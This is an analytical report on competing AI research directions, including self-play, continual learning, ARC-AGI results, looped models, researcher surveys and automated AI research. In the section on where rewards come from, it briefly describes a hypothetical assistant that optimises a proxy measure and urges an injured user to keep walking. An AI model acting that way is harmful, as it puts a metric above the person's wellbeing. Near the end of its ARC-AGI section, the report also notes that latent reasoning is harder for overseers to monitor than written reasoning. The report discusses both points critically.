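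1. The network looked at a position and produced a probability p(a) for each move a, along with an estimate v of the final result.
2. A search program used these outputs to explore possible continuations, which gave improved move probabilities π(a).
3. The program played both sides of the game to the end and recorded the result z.
4. Training reduced the following loss, which made the network's moves more like those the search had chosen and its estimate closer to the actual result:

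L = (z − v)² − Σ π(a)·log p(a)

The better network made the next search stronger. AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess in nine hours. In a match of 1,000 games against Stockfish, then the leading chess program, it won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest.

But Go and chess are unusually easy to learn in this way. A game of Go between two players choosing random moves still has a winner, so even the first game contains useful information. A language model with random weights and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has a one in 10^50 chance of writing a particular ten-token answer, so it would almost never earn a reward. R1-Zero avoided this problem by starting from a pretrained model. The idea that agents will learn *mainly* from experience is therefore much more plausible than the idea that they will need no human data.

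### Learning how to learn

Trial and error can also improve the learning method. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, published in *Nature* in 2025, Oh, Farquhar, Silver and colleagues automated the search for a reinforcement-learning rule. Many agents trained in a wide range of simulated environments. A separate network determined how each agent updated its behaviour and predictions, and an outer training loop adjusted that network so that the agents earned more reward.

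The resulting rule beat all existing rules on a standard set of 57 Atari games. It also outperformed several leading methods on benchmarks that were not used to discover it. This is good evidence that learning rules can carry over to new games, and it could speed up later research in the field. However, every environment came with a score, and the rule only specifies how an agent learns from a reward, so someone still has to supply the reward.

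### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver left Google DeepMind in late 2025 to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence* reports that he considers language models fundamentally limited because they depend on human knowledge. He has compared human data to fossil fuel and systems that learn for themselves to renewable fuel.

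Ineffable raised $1.1 billion in 2026, at a valuation of $5.1 billion, from investors including Sequoia, Lightspeed, Nvidia and Google, according to City AM's *Former Deepmind star lands $1.1bn backing for AI startup*. The British government's Sovereign AI Fund also invested, according to StartupCafe's *Cea mai mare finanțare seed primită de un startup european*. The company plans to build "superlearners", agents that develop new abilities in simulated environments without human input.

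Ineffable Intelligence has since begun to assemble computing power and staff. Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, reported that the company will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reported in September that it had given six recruits the title of cofounder. They include Junhyuk Oh, the first author of the *Nature* paper, and that hire suggests that machine-discovered learning rules may be part of the plan. The funding reflects investors' confidence in Silver, but it is little evidence of whether his approach will work outside games.

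### Where the reward comes from

The main obstacle is finding a reward when no program can check the result, which is also a problem for reasoning training outside mathematics and programming. Silver and Sutton propose using real-world measurements as the reward. A fitness assistant, for instance, could learn from its user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps, and the user's feedback would adjust how much each one counts.

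Any such measurement can differ from what the user wants. An assistant rewarded for a user's step count might urge someone with an injured knee to keep walking. User feedback could correct this, but it would bring back the human judgement that Silver and Sutton hoped to rely on less. It is also hard to tell what caused an improvement. A person may sleep better because of the assistant's advice or because a stressful project has ended.

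Real-world results also arrive slowly. Suppose a company could test 1,000 business decisions at once but had to wait a week for each result. Running 44 million trials, as many as the games of chess AlphaZero played, would take over 840 years. An agent that starts with human knowledge would need far fewer trials, and simulations could speed up the rest, but a simulation of customers or patients has to be accurate in the ways that matter.

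Learning from experience should therefore advance first in fields where measurements are fast and hard to fake, such as chip design, some laboratory work and the control of machines. Progress in management or policy advice would need a better source of reward, and none of the methods above provides one.

### The case for notes and frequent retraining

A deployed model may get many of the benefits of continual learning without changes to its weights. An agent that writes 1,000 tokens of notes a day produces 365,000 a year, which fits in Kimi K3's million-token context window. The agent can put longer records in a searchable store or condense them, as in K3's BrowseComp test.

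Developers can also use failures from thousands of deployments to train the next model. GPT-6.2 Astra followed GPT-6 Astra by about two months, so lessons could reach users quickly. Every user would benefit from them, and the developer could test each new version before release. AI systems have improved very quickly this way, so frozen weights probably haven't held them back much so far.

The counterargument is that notes store instructions better than skill. A person can read a full account of how to play the violin and still play badly. A model with frozen weights has to work out how to apply its notes each time it reads them, and longer notes take more computation. Retraining builds skill, but a shared model can't easily learn one company's confidential methods or one user's habits. The Decoder reports that Jerry Tworek, who helped build OpenAI's reasoning models and has since founded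 Core Automation, considers continuous learning one of the last critical missing pieces.

A larger version of the Manchu and Kalamang experiment could test which of these views is right. Researchers would give copies of one strong model a long sequence of unfamiliar skills to learn, perhaps 50 invented programming languages, each with a manual and exercises. One copy would keep its weights frozen but could write notes, search them and load only the relevant manual. A second copy could do all this and also update its weights. Both would be allowed the same total amount of computation, including any used to reread notes. After each new language, the researchers would test both copies on unseen problems in that language and all the earlier ones, and on problems that combine several languages.

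If notes are enough, the frozen copy should keep up with the copy that updates its weights as the number of languages grows. If skill has to be in the weights, the updating copy should do better, particularly on the combined problems and when little computation is available for each answer. It would also have to keep its original abilities, since a model that learned 50 new languages but got worse at Python would be a poor replacement for the original.

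## Small recursive networks and program search

Researchers with very different approaches to AI have competed on the same set of visual puzzles, ARC-AGI, which François Chollet introduced in 2019 while he was a researcher at Google. People find the puzzles fairly easy, but for years AI systems solved few of them.

Each puzzle gives two or three examples, each with an input grid and the matching output grid. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new input. In one puzzle, the inputs show green lines on a black background, and in the outputs every black area the lines enclose has turned yellow. The solver gets two attempts, and an answer counts only if every cell is right.

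ARC Prize (2024), the foundation that runs the ARC benchmark, described its million-dollar competition as a test of whether human-level AI needs new ideas. The best score rose from 33 to 55.5 percent during that year's contest. In 2025, two very small networks seemed to offer such an idea.

### Refining an answer with a small network

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), from the Singapore laboratory Sapient, has 27 million parameters. Its two small transformers, one updating more often than the other, revise a draft answer over up to 16 rounds. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) compares this design to the brain and presents it as an alternative to reasoning in written steps.

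Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, simplified it into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a single network with two layers and 7 million parameters. The network works with the puzzle x, its current answer y and a set of working vectors z:

z ← f(x, y, z), six times

y ← f(y, z), once

Training proceeds as follows:

1. The network updates z six times and then y once. It repeats this sequence three times.
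2. A program compares y with the correct answer and adjusts the weights, using only the last of the three sequences to save memory.
3. The network starts the next round from its improved y and z, for up to 16 rounds.

The network has only two layers but reuses them, so each round applies 42 layers and 16 rounds apply 672. This repetition suits problems like the green-line puzzle. A black cell is enclosed if no path leads from it to the edge, and a network could find enclosed cells by marking cells at the edge and spreading the marks a little further on each pass.

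| | HRM | TRM |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku-Extreme (1,000 training puzzles) | 55.0 percent | 87.4 percent |
| Maze-Hard (1,000 training mazes) | 74.5 percent | 85.3 percent |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 40.3 percent | 44.6 percent |
| ARC-AGI-2, a harder set from 2025 | 5.0 percent | 7.8 percent |

These scores come from different versions of TRM. The version that produced the Sudoku result has no attention and solved none of the mazes. On ARC-AGI-1, TRM beat DeepSeek's R1 (15.8 percent) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (37.0 percent), but not Grok 4 (66.7 percent).

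Enlarging TRM's network to four layers, with fewer repetitions, lowered its Sudoku score to 79.5 percent. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that small networks overfit less when data are scarce, but has no theory to explain why recursion helps so much.

### What produced HRM's score

ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* tested HRM on puzzles that are not available online. It scored 32 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 2 percent on ARC-AGI-2. The foundation then changed one part of the system at a time, using the public puzzles:

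| Change | Effect on the ARC-AGI-1 score |
|---|---|
| Replace HRM's two networks with an ordinary transformer of the same size | About 5 points lower |
| Allow one refinement of the answer instead of none | 13 points higher |
| Train on 400 puzzles instead of 960 | 31 percent instead of 41 |
| Make 30 altered copies of each puzzle instead of 1,000 | Within 4 percent of the best result |

The brain-inspired hierarchy therefore contributed little compared with repeated refinement, which mattered most during training. A model trained with 16 rounds of refinement scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single round, even when both used only one round to answer.

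The 400 remaining puzzles in the table's third row were the test puzzles themselves. HRM trained on their examples, but never on the answers it had to predict, and learned a separate code for each altered copy of each puzzle. When it answers, it receives only the new input and the code, not the examples, so it can't attempt a puzzle that was missing from its training.

TRM uses the same kind of code, which makes its parameter count misleading. Each code contains 512 numbers, so by a rough calculation, the codes for 1,000 copies of each of 960 puzzles add about 490 million numbers to the 7 million parameters.

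Small networks also need more computation than their size suggests, as *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) points out. TRM answers 1,000 altered copies of each ARC puzzle and submits the most common results. For a full-sized grid, that takes roughly as much arithmetic as a language model with 100 billion active parameters needs to write 20,000 tokens.

### Searching for a program

Program search looks for an explicit rule instead. A program for the green-line puzzle could mark every black cell that a path can reach from the edge without crossing green, then turn the remaining black cells yellow. A search system runs many candidate programs on the example inputs and keeps those that reproduce every output. Several rules may still fit. If all the enclosed areas in the examples are small, "turn small black areas yellow" might pass too.

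There are far too many candidate programs to try them all. A set of 100 basic operations gives 10 billion possible sequences of five. Researchers can shorten the list by choosing operations by hand, but then the search can't find a rule that needs an operation they left out.

Language models made the search much more practical because they can write plausible programs in ordinary code from the examples. If one program in 100 is right, 300 independent attempts have a 95 percent chance of including a correct one. The computer checks each attempt, and the model can use the errors to write a better version. SOAR, which ARC Prize recognised in its 2025 awards, also trains the language model on its own search attempts and solved up to 52 percent of ARC-AGI-1. Researchers call such combinations of neural networks and explicit rules neurosymbolic.

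ARC Prize regards training small recursive networks as another form of program search, where the search is for weights that carry out the rule. But nobody can read the rule from the weights or easily check it, so the foundation suspects that HRM won't generalise well.

### From 3 to 95 percent on ARC-AGI-2

General-purpose language models soon overtook the small networks:

| System | Date | ARC-AGI-2 score |
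|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | May 2025 | 3.0 percent |
| TRM | October 2025 | 7.8 percent |
| Best entry in the 2025 competition | late 2025 | 24 percent |
| GPT-5.2 with Poetiq's software | late 2025 | 75 percent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 92.5 percent |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 95.0 percent |

These systems did not all face the same puzzles or the same limits on spending. ARC Prize lists the scores for o3 and GPT-5.6 Sol, while the figure for Astra comes from OpenAI's table. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the competition entry cost only $0.20 per puzzle. The start-up Poetiq tested its own system, and The Decoder compares its score with an average of 60 percent for human test-takers. Poetiq changed only the prompts and the code around GPT-5.2, without training the model further.

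Developers can also train their models on public puzzles and similar artificial ones, so some of the improvement may come from practice with this type of puzzle, though the scores alone don't show how much.

### ARC-AGI-3 and its two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small games that come without instructions, so a player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. The best models initially scored below 1 percent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that the models often noticed what an action did without working out the general rule, or mistook the game for one they already knew.

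Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent in July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results from two harnesses, the software that connects a model to the games. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations.

| Astra's reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
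|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 percent | 98.6 percent |
| High | 54.8 percent | 99.9 percent |
| Low | 17.5 percent | 98.0 percent |
| None | 35.2 percent | 96.7 percent |

With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7 percent even with reasoning switched off, so most of the gap probably comes from retaining what happened earlier in the game rather than from longer reasoning about each move.

The choice of harness affects comparisons between models. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises news reports, including its own, that set Astra's 99.9 percent against 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7 percent, which is still eight times higher. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had also obtained 38.3 percent from Sol by preserving its reasoning and condensing its conversations.

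Neither harness contains a strategy for a particular game. This matters because in earlier tests, Claude Opus 4.6 with hand-written software scored 97.1 percent on a familiar game but zero on an unfamiliar one, The Decoder reports.

Ideas from program search also contributed to Astra's success. It recorded each game's objects, rules and planned moves in its own compact notation. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote programs to model each game and plan its moves, and checked their predictions against what happened. Tycho, an entry on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, builds and tests a similar program for each game and scored 100 percent on the public demonstration set. The language model now proposes the rules, and ordinary code can test them.

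### Did ARC-AGI prove that AI needed a new approach?

Low ARC-AGI scores were good evidence that larger pretrained models were not enough by themselves, but they didn't show that researchers would have to abandon language models. Reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better memory between turns seem to have been enough, although OpenAI hasn't disclosed how it built Astra, and a change of architecture may also have helped.

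A failed benchmark shows that today's systems can't do a task, but showing that a whole approach can't do it also requires a reason why more compute or better training wouldn't help. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing more actions than people, even after they could finish the games. With the Provider Adapter, Astra instead used fewer actions than the typical successful player on 96 percent of levels.

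The foundation says that Astra's high scores don't prove it has reached human-level general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals. Success in them is weak evidence of how well Astra would do work whose goals are vague or change partway through.

The scores also don't show how efficiently these systems learn. Astra needed few actions in each new game, but only after pretraining. OpenAI hasn't published the size of Astra's training set, but MiniMax's M2 learned from 29.2 trillion tokens, which would take a person about 500,000 years to read at eight hours a day. TRM learned Sudoku from 1,000 puzzles and their altered copies, so small networks may still be useful for narrow tasks with little data. However, an ordinary program can solve Sudoku without any training data.

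Small networks don't match human energy efficiency either. TRM's ARC training ran on four H100 chips for about three days, which would use roughly 200 kilowatt-hours if each chip drew its rated 700 watts. A human brain uses about 20 watts, so spending five minutes on each of the 400 test puzzles would take it less than 1 kilowatt-hour.

Astra's energy use is unknown, but the run in which it scored 99.9 percent cost $18,817. ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games, so the run cost at least $139 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 if they completed it.

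### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

Larger language models can use the same kind of repetition as TRM. A looped language model passes its vectors through the same block of layers several times before it produces a token. In latent reasoning, these changing vectors replace some or all of the written reasoning steps.

The main attraction is that vectors can hold more information than words. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits, while a vector of 4,096 two-byte numbers can hold 65,536. In theory, a model could represent several possible solutions at once instead of committing to one in writing. But as with the memory of state-space models, a model may not learn to use this capacity well.

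Some looped models pass only the changing vectors to the next pass, while others reread the original input on every pass (*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, 2026). *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) proposes refining a fixed set of latent steps together instead of producing them one after another, much as a diffusion model refines a block of text.

Published looped models are still small, mostly between 1 billion and 3.5 billion parameters. Ouro, released in 2025, has some of the best results so far. Its developers reported that its models of 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters matched ordinary models with up to 12 billion. But Ouro saves more memory than computation, because it runs its layers four times. The larger version does about as much arithmetic per token as an ordinary model with 10 billion parameters.

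Looping may save training compute when text is scarce, as it did in the small experiment by Chen and colleagues, but nobody has shown a comparable gain on the trillions of tokens that frontier models use.

Extra loops should also let a trained model work longer on harder problems, but *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that this doesn't work reliably, especially in Ouro. Written reasoning, the method behind o1 and its successors, has a much better record. People can also read its intermediate steps, which helps them check a model for unsafe behaviour.

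## How the evidence for the research directions compares

Developers now use reasoning training on almost every frontier model, but researchers have tested most continual learning methods on models with a few billion parameters. The table compares all seven directions. In its last column, "cheaper" means a method reaches the same result with less compute or data.

| Direction | Largest published scale | Matched baseline | Independent replication | Use in leading products | Effect the evidence supports |
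|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models | Frontier models | Yes, R1 and V3 share a base model | Yes, several laboratories | Nearly all | Cheaper; new abilities disputed |
| Alternatives to attention | 2.8 trillion parameters | Yes, at 48 billion parameters | Partial; results vary with the mechanism | Yes, as hybrids | Cheaper, mainly on long texts |
| Text diffusion | 100 billion parameters | Yes, in much smaller models | Higher training cost confirmed; data advantage disputed | Specialist products | Faster answers for single users, but costlier training |
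| Multimodal training | Frontier models, with secret recipes | Yes, in small models | Partial; studies disagree about harm to text | Yes | New visual abilities; no clear gain in text |
| World models | 7 billion parameters in robot tests | No, rivals differed in size or age | Little | Simulators and driving | Less robot data for short tasks |
| Learning from experience (updates after training) | 8 billion parameters | Yes, in small models | Partial | None known | Possibly new abilities, over short tests |
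| Small recursive networks | 3.5 billion parameters, in looped language models | Yes, at 27 million parameters | Yes for repeated refinement, no for HRM's hierarchy | None known | Cheaper on narrow puzzles |

There is no good evidence that any of the seven research directions has a steeper scaling curve. The clearest example of a steeper curve is still the transformer's advantage over the LSTM.

### What each column measures

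The largest model and the best comparison usually come from different experiments. Kimi K3 has 58 times as many parameters as the models in Moonshot's matched test, so it shows that a hybrid can work at that size but not how much the hybrid design helped.

A matched baseline is an ordinary model trained on the same data as the new design, with the same compute and equally careful tuning. Tuning is the hardest to match, because researchers tend to spend more time on their own design. In one diffusion experiment, stronger weight decay for both models removed diffusion's lead.

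Replication by another team guards against this bias. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google reimplemented many published changes to the transformer in a single codebase. Most did not meaningfully improve performance. Those that did were mainly minor changes or had been developed in the same codebase.

A method's use in a leading product shows that it works in practice. However, a company may adopt a method to save money on serving users, and closed laboratories may use methods they haven't disclosed.

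### Why small-scale gains often shrink

Some small-scale gains are luck. Suppose a laboratory tries 20 changes that have no effect, and the scores of identical training runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The best of the 20 will appear to help by about 0.9 points on average. If the laboratory then tests only that change in a larger model, the gain will probably vanish, but the larger scale won't be the cause.

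Gains from different improvements also overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues combined their improvements to a small transformer, the total gain was much smaller than the separate results implied. A design that builds in a helpful assumption, such as that nearby pixels belong together, helps most when data are scarce, because a larger model with more data can learn that assumption from the data.

Other problems appear only in larger models, as MiniMax found when its hybrids became worse at connecting distant clues. Advantages can also grow with scale, as the transformer's lead over the LSTM did. A small test can therefore overstate or understate how well a method will work in a large model, so it is a poor guide unless researchers repeat it at several sizes and fit a curve to the results.

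### Additions to the transformer

Most of the successful ideas in the table have become additions to the transformer. Reasoning models kept the architecture and changed the training. The best hybrids keep some full-attention layers, and Google made DiffusionGemma from an autoregressive model. Hope's new memory recalled details much better when the model also kept full attention. Even V-JEPA 2, from LeCun's rival programme, answered questions about videos well once its developers connected it to a language model.

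Cost explains much of this. Google's conversion used less than 10 percent of the original model's training tokens. If the same proportion were enough for a frontier model whose training compute cost $500 million, the conversion would cost at most about $50 million. Testing a design at that scale would cost the full $500 million if it couldn't reuse existing weights.

The transformer is an exception, since it replaced the LSTM almost completely. Its advantage grew with compute, so keeping parts of the old design would have wasted more and more compute. A method that offers a constant saving in compute gives developers less reason to start again. This suggests that the directions in the table are likely to be absorbed, but that a future method whose performance improves much faster with compute may not be.

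Some of the changes described as "absorbed" are also large. Most of Kimi K3's attention layers no longer use full attention, and if later models replaced full attention in the rest, they would have little in common with the 2017 design. Ineffable Intelligence's plan to build AI that learns without human data would be harder to absorb, because it does without the pretrained model that the other methods build on.

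### Do the alternatives need less compute?

The successful new directions have needed a lot of compute, although supporters often present new directions as a way to avoid ever larger training runs. Reinforcement learning has begun to use as much compute as pretraining, and diffusion models need several times more training compute than autoregressive ones when fresh text is plentiful. World Labs says that its Atlas model improves with more training compute. Ineffable Intelligence and Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, have arranged to use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips.

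No alternative in the table has produced a broadly capable system from scratch with little compute. TRM's training on ARC puzzles took four chips about three days, but TRM works only on narrow puzzles. Sparse memory updates change only a tiny part of a model, but they start from one that is already pretrained.

### Three views of the path to AGI

Sarma and colleagues ask whether scaling today's methods will be sufficient for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They sort expert opinion into three archetypes:

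| Archetype | Main belief | Expected timing |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalists | More compute, small algorithmic improvements and AI-assisted research will be enough | AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s |
| Paradigm shift advocates | Deep learning needs new ideas as well as scale | AGI from the mid-2030s to the 2040s, or after 2050 for the most sceptical |
| Economic skeptics | AGI may come soon, but companies and institutions will adopt it slowly | Economic transformation in the 2040s or later |

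The researchers don't endorse any of these views in their study. Language models drafted its text under their direction. The third view is about a different question from the other two, so a person can expect AGI by 2030 and still be an economic skeptic.

When existing systems absorb a new idea, it is harder to tell whether the paradigm shift advocates or the maximalists were right. Reasoning training was a new idea, which supports the paradigm shift advocates, but it also used existing architectures and worked better with more compute, as the maximalists would expect. If a frontier transformer gained the ability to keep learning after release, both groups could again claim to have been right. Forecasters would learn more by asking each group which abilities it expects to be missing at a given level of compute, and what it would count as a new architecture.

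### What surveys of researchers can tell us

AAAI, a professional association for AI researchers, surveyed 475 people for a March 2025 report on the future of the field. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76 percent thought that scaling current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The panel behind the report also pointed to gaps in long-term planning, continual learning and memory for past events.

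This is good evidence that many researchers were sceptical, but the sample doesn't represent the people building frontier systems. Two-thirds of respondents worked mainly in academia, 19 percent worked in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Respondents could also skip questions, and only slightly more than 55 percent, or roughly 260 people, answered the section on reasoning. Professional interests could influence answers on both sides, since academics have more to contribute if AI needs new ideas and company researchers have more to gain if large computers are enough.

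Respondents may also have understood the question differently, since in early 2025 reasoning models could be seen as part of the current approach or as a departure from it. In the section on reasoning, 61.8 percent estimated that symbolic methods, which manipulate explicit rules and facts, would have to make up at least half of the techniques in a system with human-level reasoning. Four months later, language models reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs written in ordinary language. That result makes the estimate look too high, although mathematics is only one kind of reasoning.

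Surveys about when AI will reach a milestone are even less useful for comparing methods. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which the median researcher gave AI a 50 percent chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. For full automation of labour, the median date was 2116. Because the forecasts changed by 69 years with the wording of the question, they are weak evidence about whether world models will overtake language models.

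The Computing Community Consortium (CCC), an American research group, held discussions with AI researchers around the same time as AAAI's study. CCC's *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (2025) disputes the idea that "AI is done, except for the scaling" and argues for exploring alternatives. Even if the 76 percent are wrong, a modest chance that scaling will fall short could justify funding other approaches, because they take years to develop.

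### Sutskever's "age of research"

Sutskever's scepticism about scaling carries particular weight because his work on AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, helped show how powerful large neural networks can be. He calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. Transformer quotes him as saying that now "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers".

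Ilya Sutskever thinks that more data, parameters and compute will still bring progress, but that the fundamental leaps of the past decade will be hard to repeat this way, according to the summary of his November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026). He considers current models' much weaker ability to generalise than people's one of their deepest problems.

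Progress since 2024 partly supports him, because reasoning training was a research idea and capabilities have improved faster since laboratories adopted it. But laboratories then scaled reasoning training too, so this progress doesn't show that scaling has stopped working. Transformer's article found little hard evidence that it would stop working soon.

SSI hasn't supplied the missing evidence. According to 机器之心, the company published no research in its first two years, and for a long time its website had only a short mission statement and a recruitment page. In August 2026, the investor Gavin Baker said SSI's first model was about to appear. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported speculation that this model could update its weights while reading a document. This would be a form of test-time training, but the speculation rested on rumours and a social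 media post about an unnamed company's model. Outsiders can't compare SSI's model with published methods until the company gives details or lets them test it.

### Why investment is weak evidence

Globes reports that SSI has raised $7 billion in total, about $5 billion of it from Nvidia. Xataka's *Mientras miramos hacia OpenAI y Anthropic, la auténtica revolución de la IA* argues that Nvidia would not have invested so much without reasonable certainty that the research was promising. But Globes expects SSI to repay the investment by buying Nvidia's chips, so Nvidia could gain from the deal even if SSI's ideas turned out to be ordinary.

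Investors also don't need to think a project will probably succeed to fund it. They valued SSI at $32 billion in its 2025 funding round. If success would make the company worth $1 trillion and failure would make it worthless, a 3.2 percent chance of success would justify that price, ignoring the time investors have to wait for a return.

Founders' reputations can replace evidence altogether. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever raises 2 billion for AI startup with no product* noted that neither SSI nor Thinking Machines Lab, another start-up with well-known founders, had clearly justified its valuation.

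The much larger sums behind the present approach have similar problems as evidence. Sarma and colleagues cite spending of over $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure by Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta, but the companies making the boldest forecasts are often the biggest spenders. They may also be spending because they fear falling behind a rival. Funding affects which experiments researchers can afford, so it helps predict where evidence will appear, but not whether it will be favourable.

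### AI systems as AI researchers

AI systems might find the next method themselves. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, for example, announced in 2025, a language model suggests changes to a program. The system runs each new version and scores it automatically, and the model then tries to improve the best ones. Genewein and colleagues list faster matrix-multiplication algorithms and better circuits for production chips among its results.

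Google DeepMind also reported that one of AlphaEvolve's improvements cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1 percent, so AI has already made AI research slightly cheaper. This saving is about as large as the industry's gain from two days of growth in training compute at the current rate.

AlphaEvolve works best when a quick test can measure success. Checking the speed of a computer routine takes seconds, but judging an architecture requires training a model with it. A quick version of that test has all the problems of small-scale experiments.

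*AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (2025) describes a system that used language models to design, code and test new forms of linear attention. It ran 1,773 experiments in 20,000 GPU-hours, an average of about 11 GPU-hours each, and reported 106 designs as state of the art. Critics objected to the comparison with AlphaGo because the models were small and the gains were modest. The longest reinforcement-learning run by Khatri and colleagues used 100,000 GPU-hours, five times as much as this whole search. Choosing the best of so many small experiments also exaggerates the gains, for the same reason as in the example with 20 useless changes.

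Older work on automated architecture search had a related weakness. In 2019, Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar found that random search did about as well as leading search algorithms on two standard benchmarks. Researchers had already chosen a space of designs in which many were good, so a clever search could add little. Searches have still found useful parts. In 2021, an evolutionary search by David So and colleagues at Google selected squaring the output of a common function inside the network, a change Nvidia later used in its Nemotron models.

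### From engineering to judgement

Kirgis and colleagues tested a broader kind of research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave the research questions from two unpublished human projects to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the projects ended similarly. These failures suggest that choosing a convincing argument and the right evidence was harder for the agents than writing code, though two cases can't establish a general success rate and newer models have appeared since.

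Sarma and colleagues describe an even more pessimistic view, in which today's systems can't make the conceptual leaps needed to invent their successors. Recent work in mathematics weakens that argument. Genewein and colleagues cite AI-generated work on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and a proposed proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum computing, which is written in a formal language that a computer can check. Such work shows that AI systems can produce original ideas. But a new learning method has no equivalent check, so success in mathematics doesn't show that these systems can recognise a good architecture from a small experiment.

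The laboratories report faster progress inside their own companies. OpenAI's Recursive Self-Improvement Index measures how well a model can contribute to building better successors. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* reports that GPT-5.6 scored 16.2 points higher on it than GPT-5.5. In its filing for a public share offering, quoted in thezvi's *AI #193*, Anthropic warns that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Companies use such filings to warn investors about things that might happen, so the warning doesn't establish that the acceleration has begun.

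Outsiders can't check most of these claims, because the records of who did what belong to the laboratories. Even honest self-reports can be wrong. Sarma and colleagues cite a METR trial in which experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with early-2025 AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. The tools have improved greatly since, but the trial is still a good reason to measure results instead of asking users. *AI #197* reports that OpenAI has published one such measurement, the perplexity of its base models over time. Those figures could help show whether pretraining is improving faster, but not how much of the improvement came from AI researchers.

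Automating a large share of the work also doesn't guarantee a large gain in speed. Suppose a project spends 40 percent of its time writing code and 60 percent waiting for experiments. If AI made the coding instantaneous, the project would finish only about 1.7 times as fast (1/0.6). To go much faster, the researchers would need more computers or better judgement about which experiments to run. If new improvements are getting harder to find, automation might be necessary just to maintain the current pace.

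### If automated research works

Successful automation would speed up work on many directions at once, so forecasters shouldn't treat the seven as separate bets. Suppose that each direction has a 10 percent chance of a major success within some period. In one version of the calculation, the chances are independent. In the other, there is a 20 percent chance that automated research works well, which raises each direction's chance to 30 percent, while otherwise each has a 5 percent chance. The average is still 10 percent, but the likely outcomes are different:

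| Major successes among the seven | Independent chances | Shared dependence on automated research |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 percent | 58 percent |
| One or two | 50 percent | 35 percent |
| Three or more | 3 percent | 7 percent |

These probabilities are only illustrative, but any shared cause of this kind makes both extremes more likely. An early success should therefore raise a forecaster's estimates for the other directions if it came from automated research, but hardly change them if it came from a lucky human insight.

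Automated research wouldn't benefit all the directions equally. Automated researchers could test a new attention layer or diffusion objective thousands of times on a computer, but a robot still needs time to move, and a study of learning over six months takes six months unless a good simulation can replace it. The standard transformer would improve too, probably faster than most alternatives, because AI systems could draw on the large body of code and published experiments that already exists for it. A competing architecture would then have to overtake a design that was improving faster than it does today.

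## How published AI scenarios treat the direction of research

Governments have to plan for AI before anyone knows which research directions will succeed. Many use scenarios, which are coherent accounts of possible futures, to find out where a plan would fail rather than to predict what will happen. The OECD, the UK government and the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations have each recently published a set of scenarios that looks ahead to about 2030. All three sets focus mainly on how fast AI will improve, and they treat new methods mostly as one possible reason for faster or slower progress.

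### The OECD's four rates of progress

Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) present the OECD's scenarios in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*. They reviewed evidence up to October 2025, interviewed nine experts in computer science and robotics, and extended existing trends to 2030. The OECD says the work also contributed to the International AI Safety Report 2026.

Each scenario scores AI from 1 to 5 on nine abilities, including language, creativity and physical manipulation. A score of 5 is roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on every ability.

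| Scenario | Scores in 2030 | Length of software task completed half the time | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | 2 to 3 | 4 hours | Existing methods reach their limits and no innovation like the transformer follows |
| Progress Slows | 2 to 4 | 2 days | Scaling brings smaller gains and new algorithms help only gradually |
| Progress Continues | 3 to 4 | 24 days | Scaling keeps working, or new methods bring similar gains |
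| Progress Accelerates | 4 to 5 | over a month | Scaling, breakthroughs and AI-assisted research combine |

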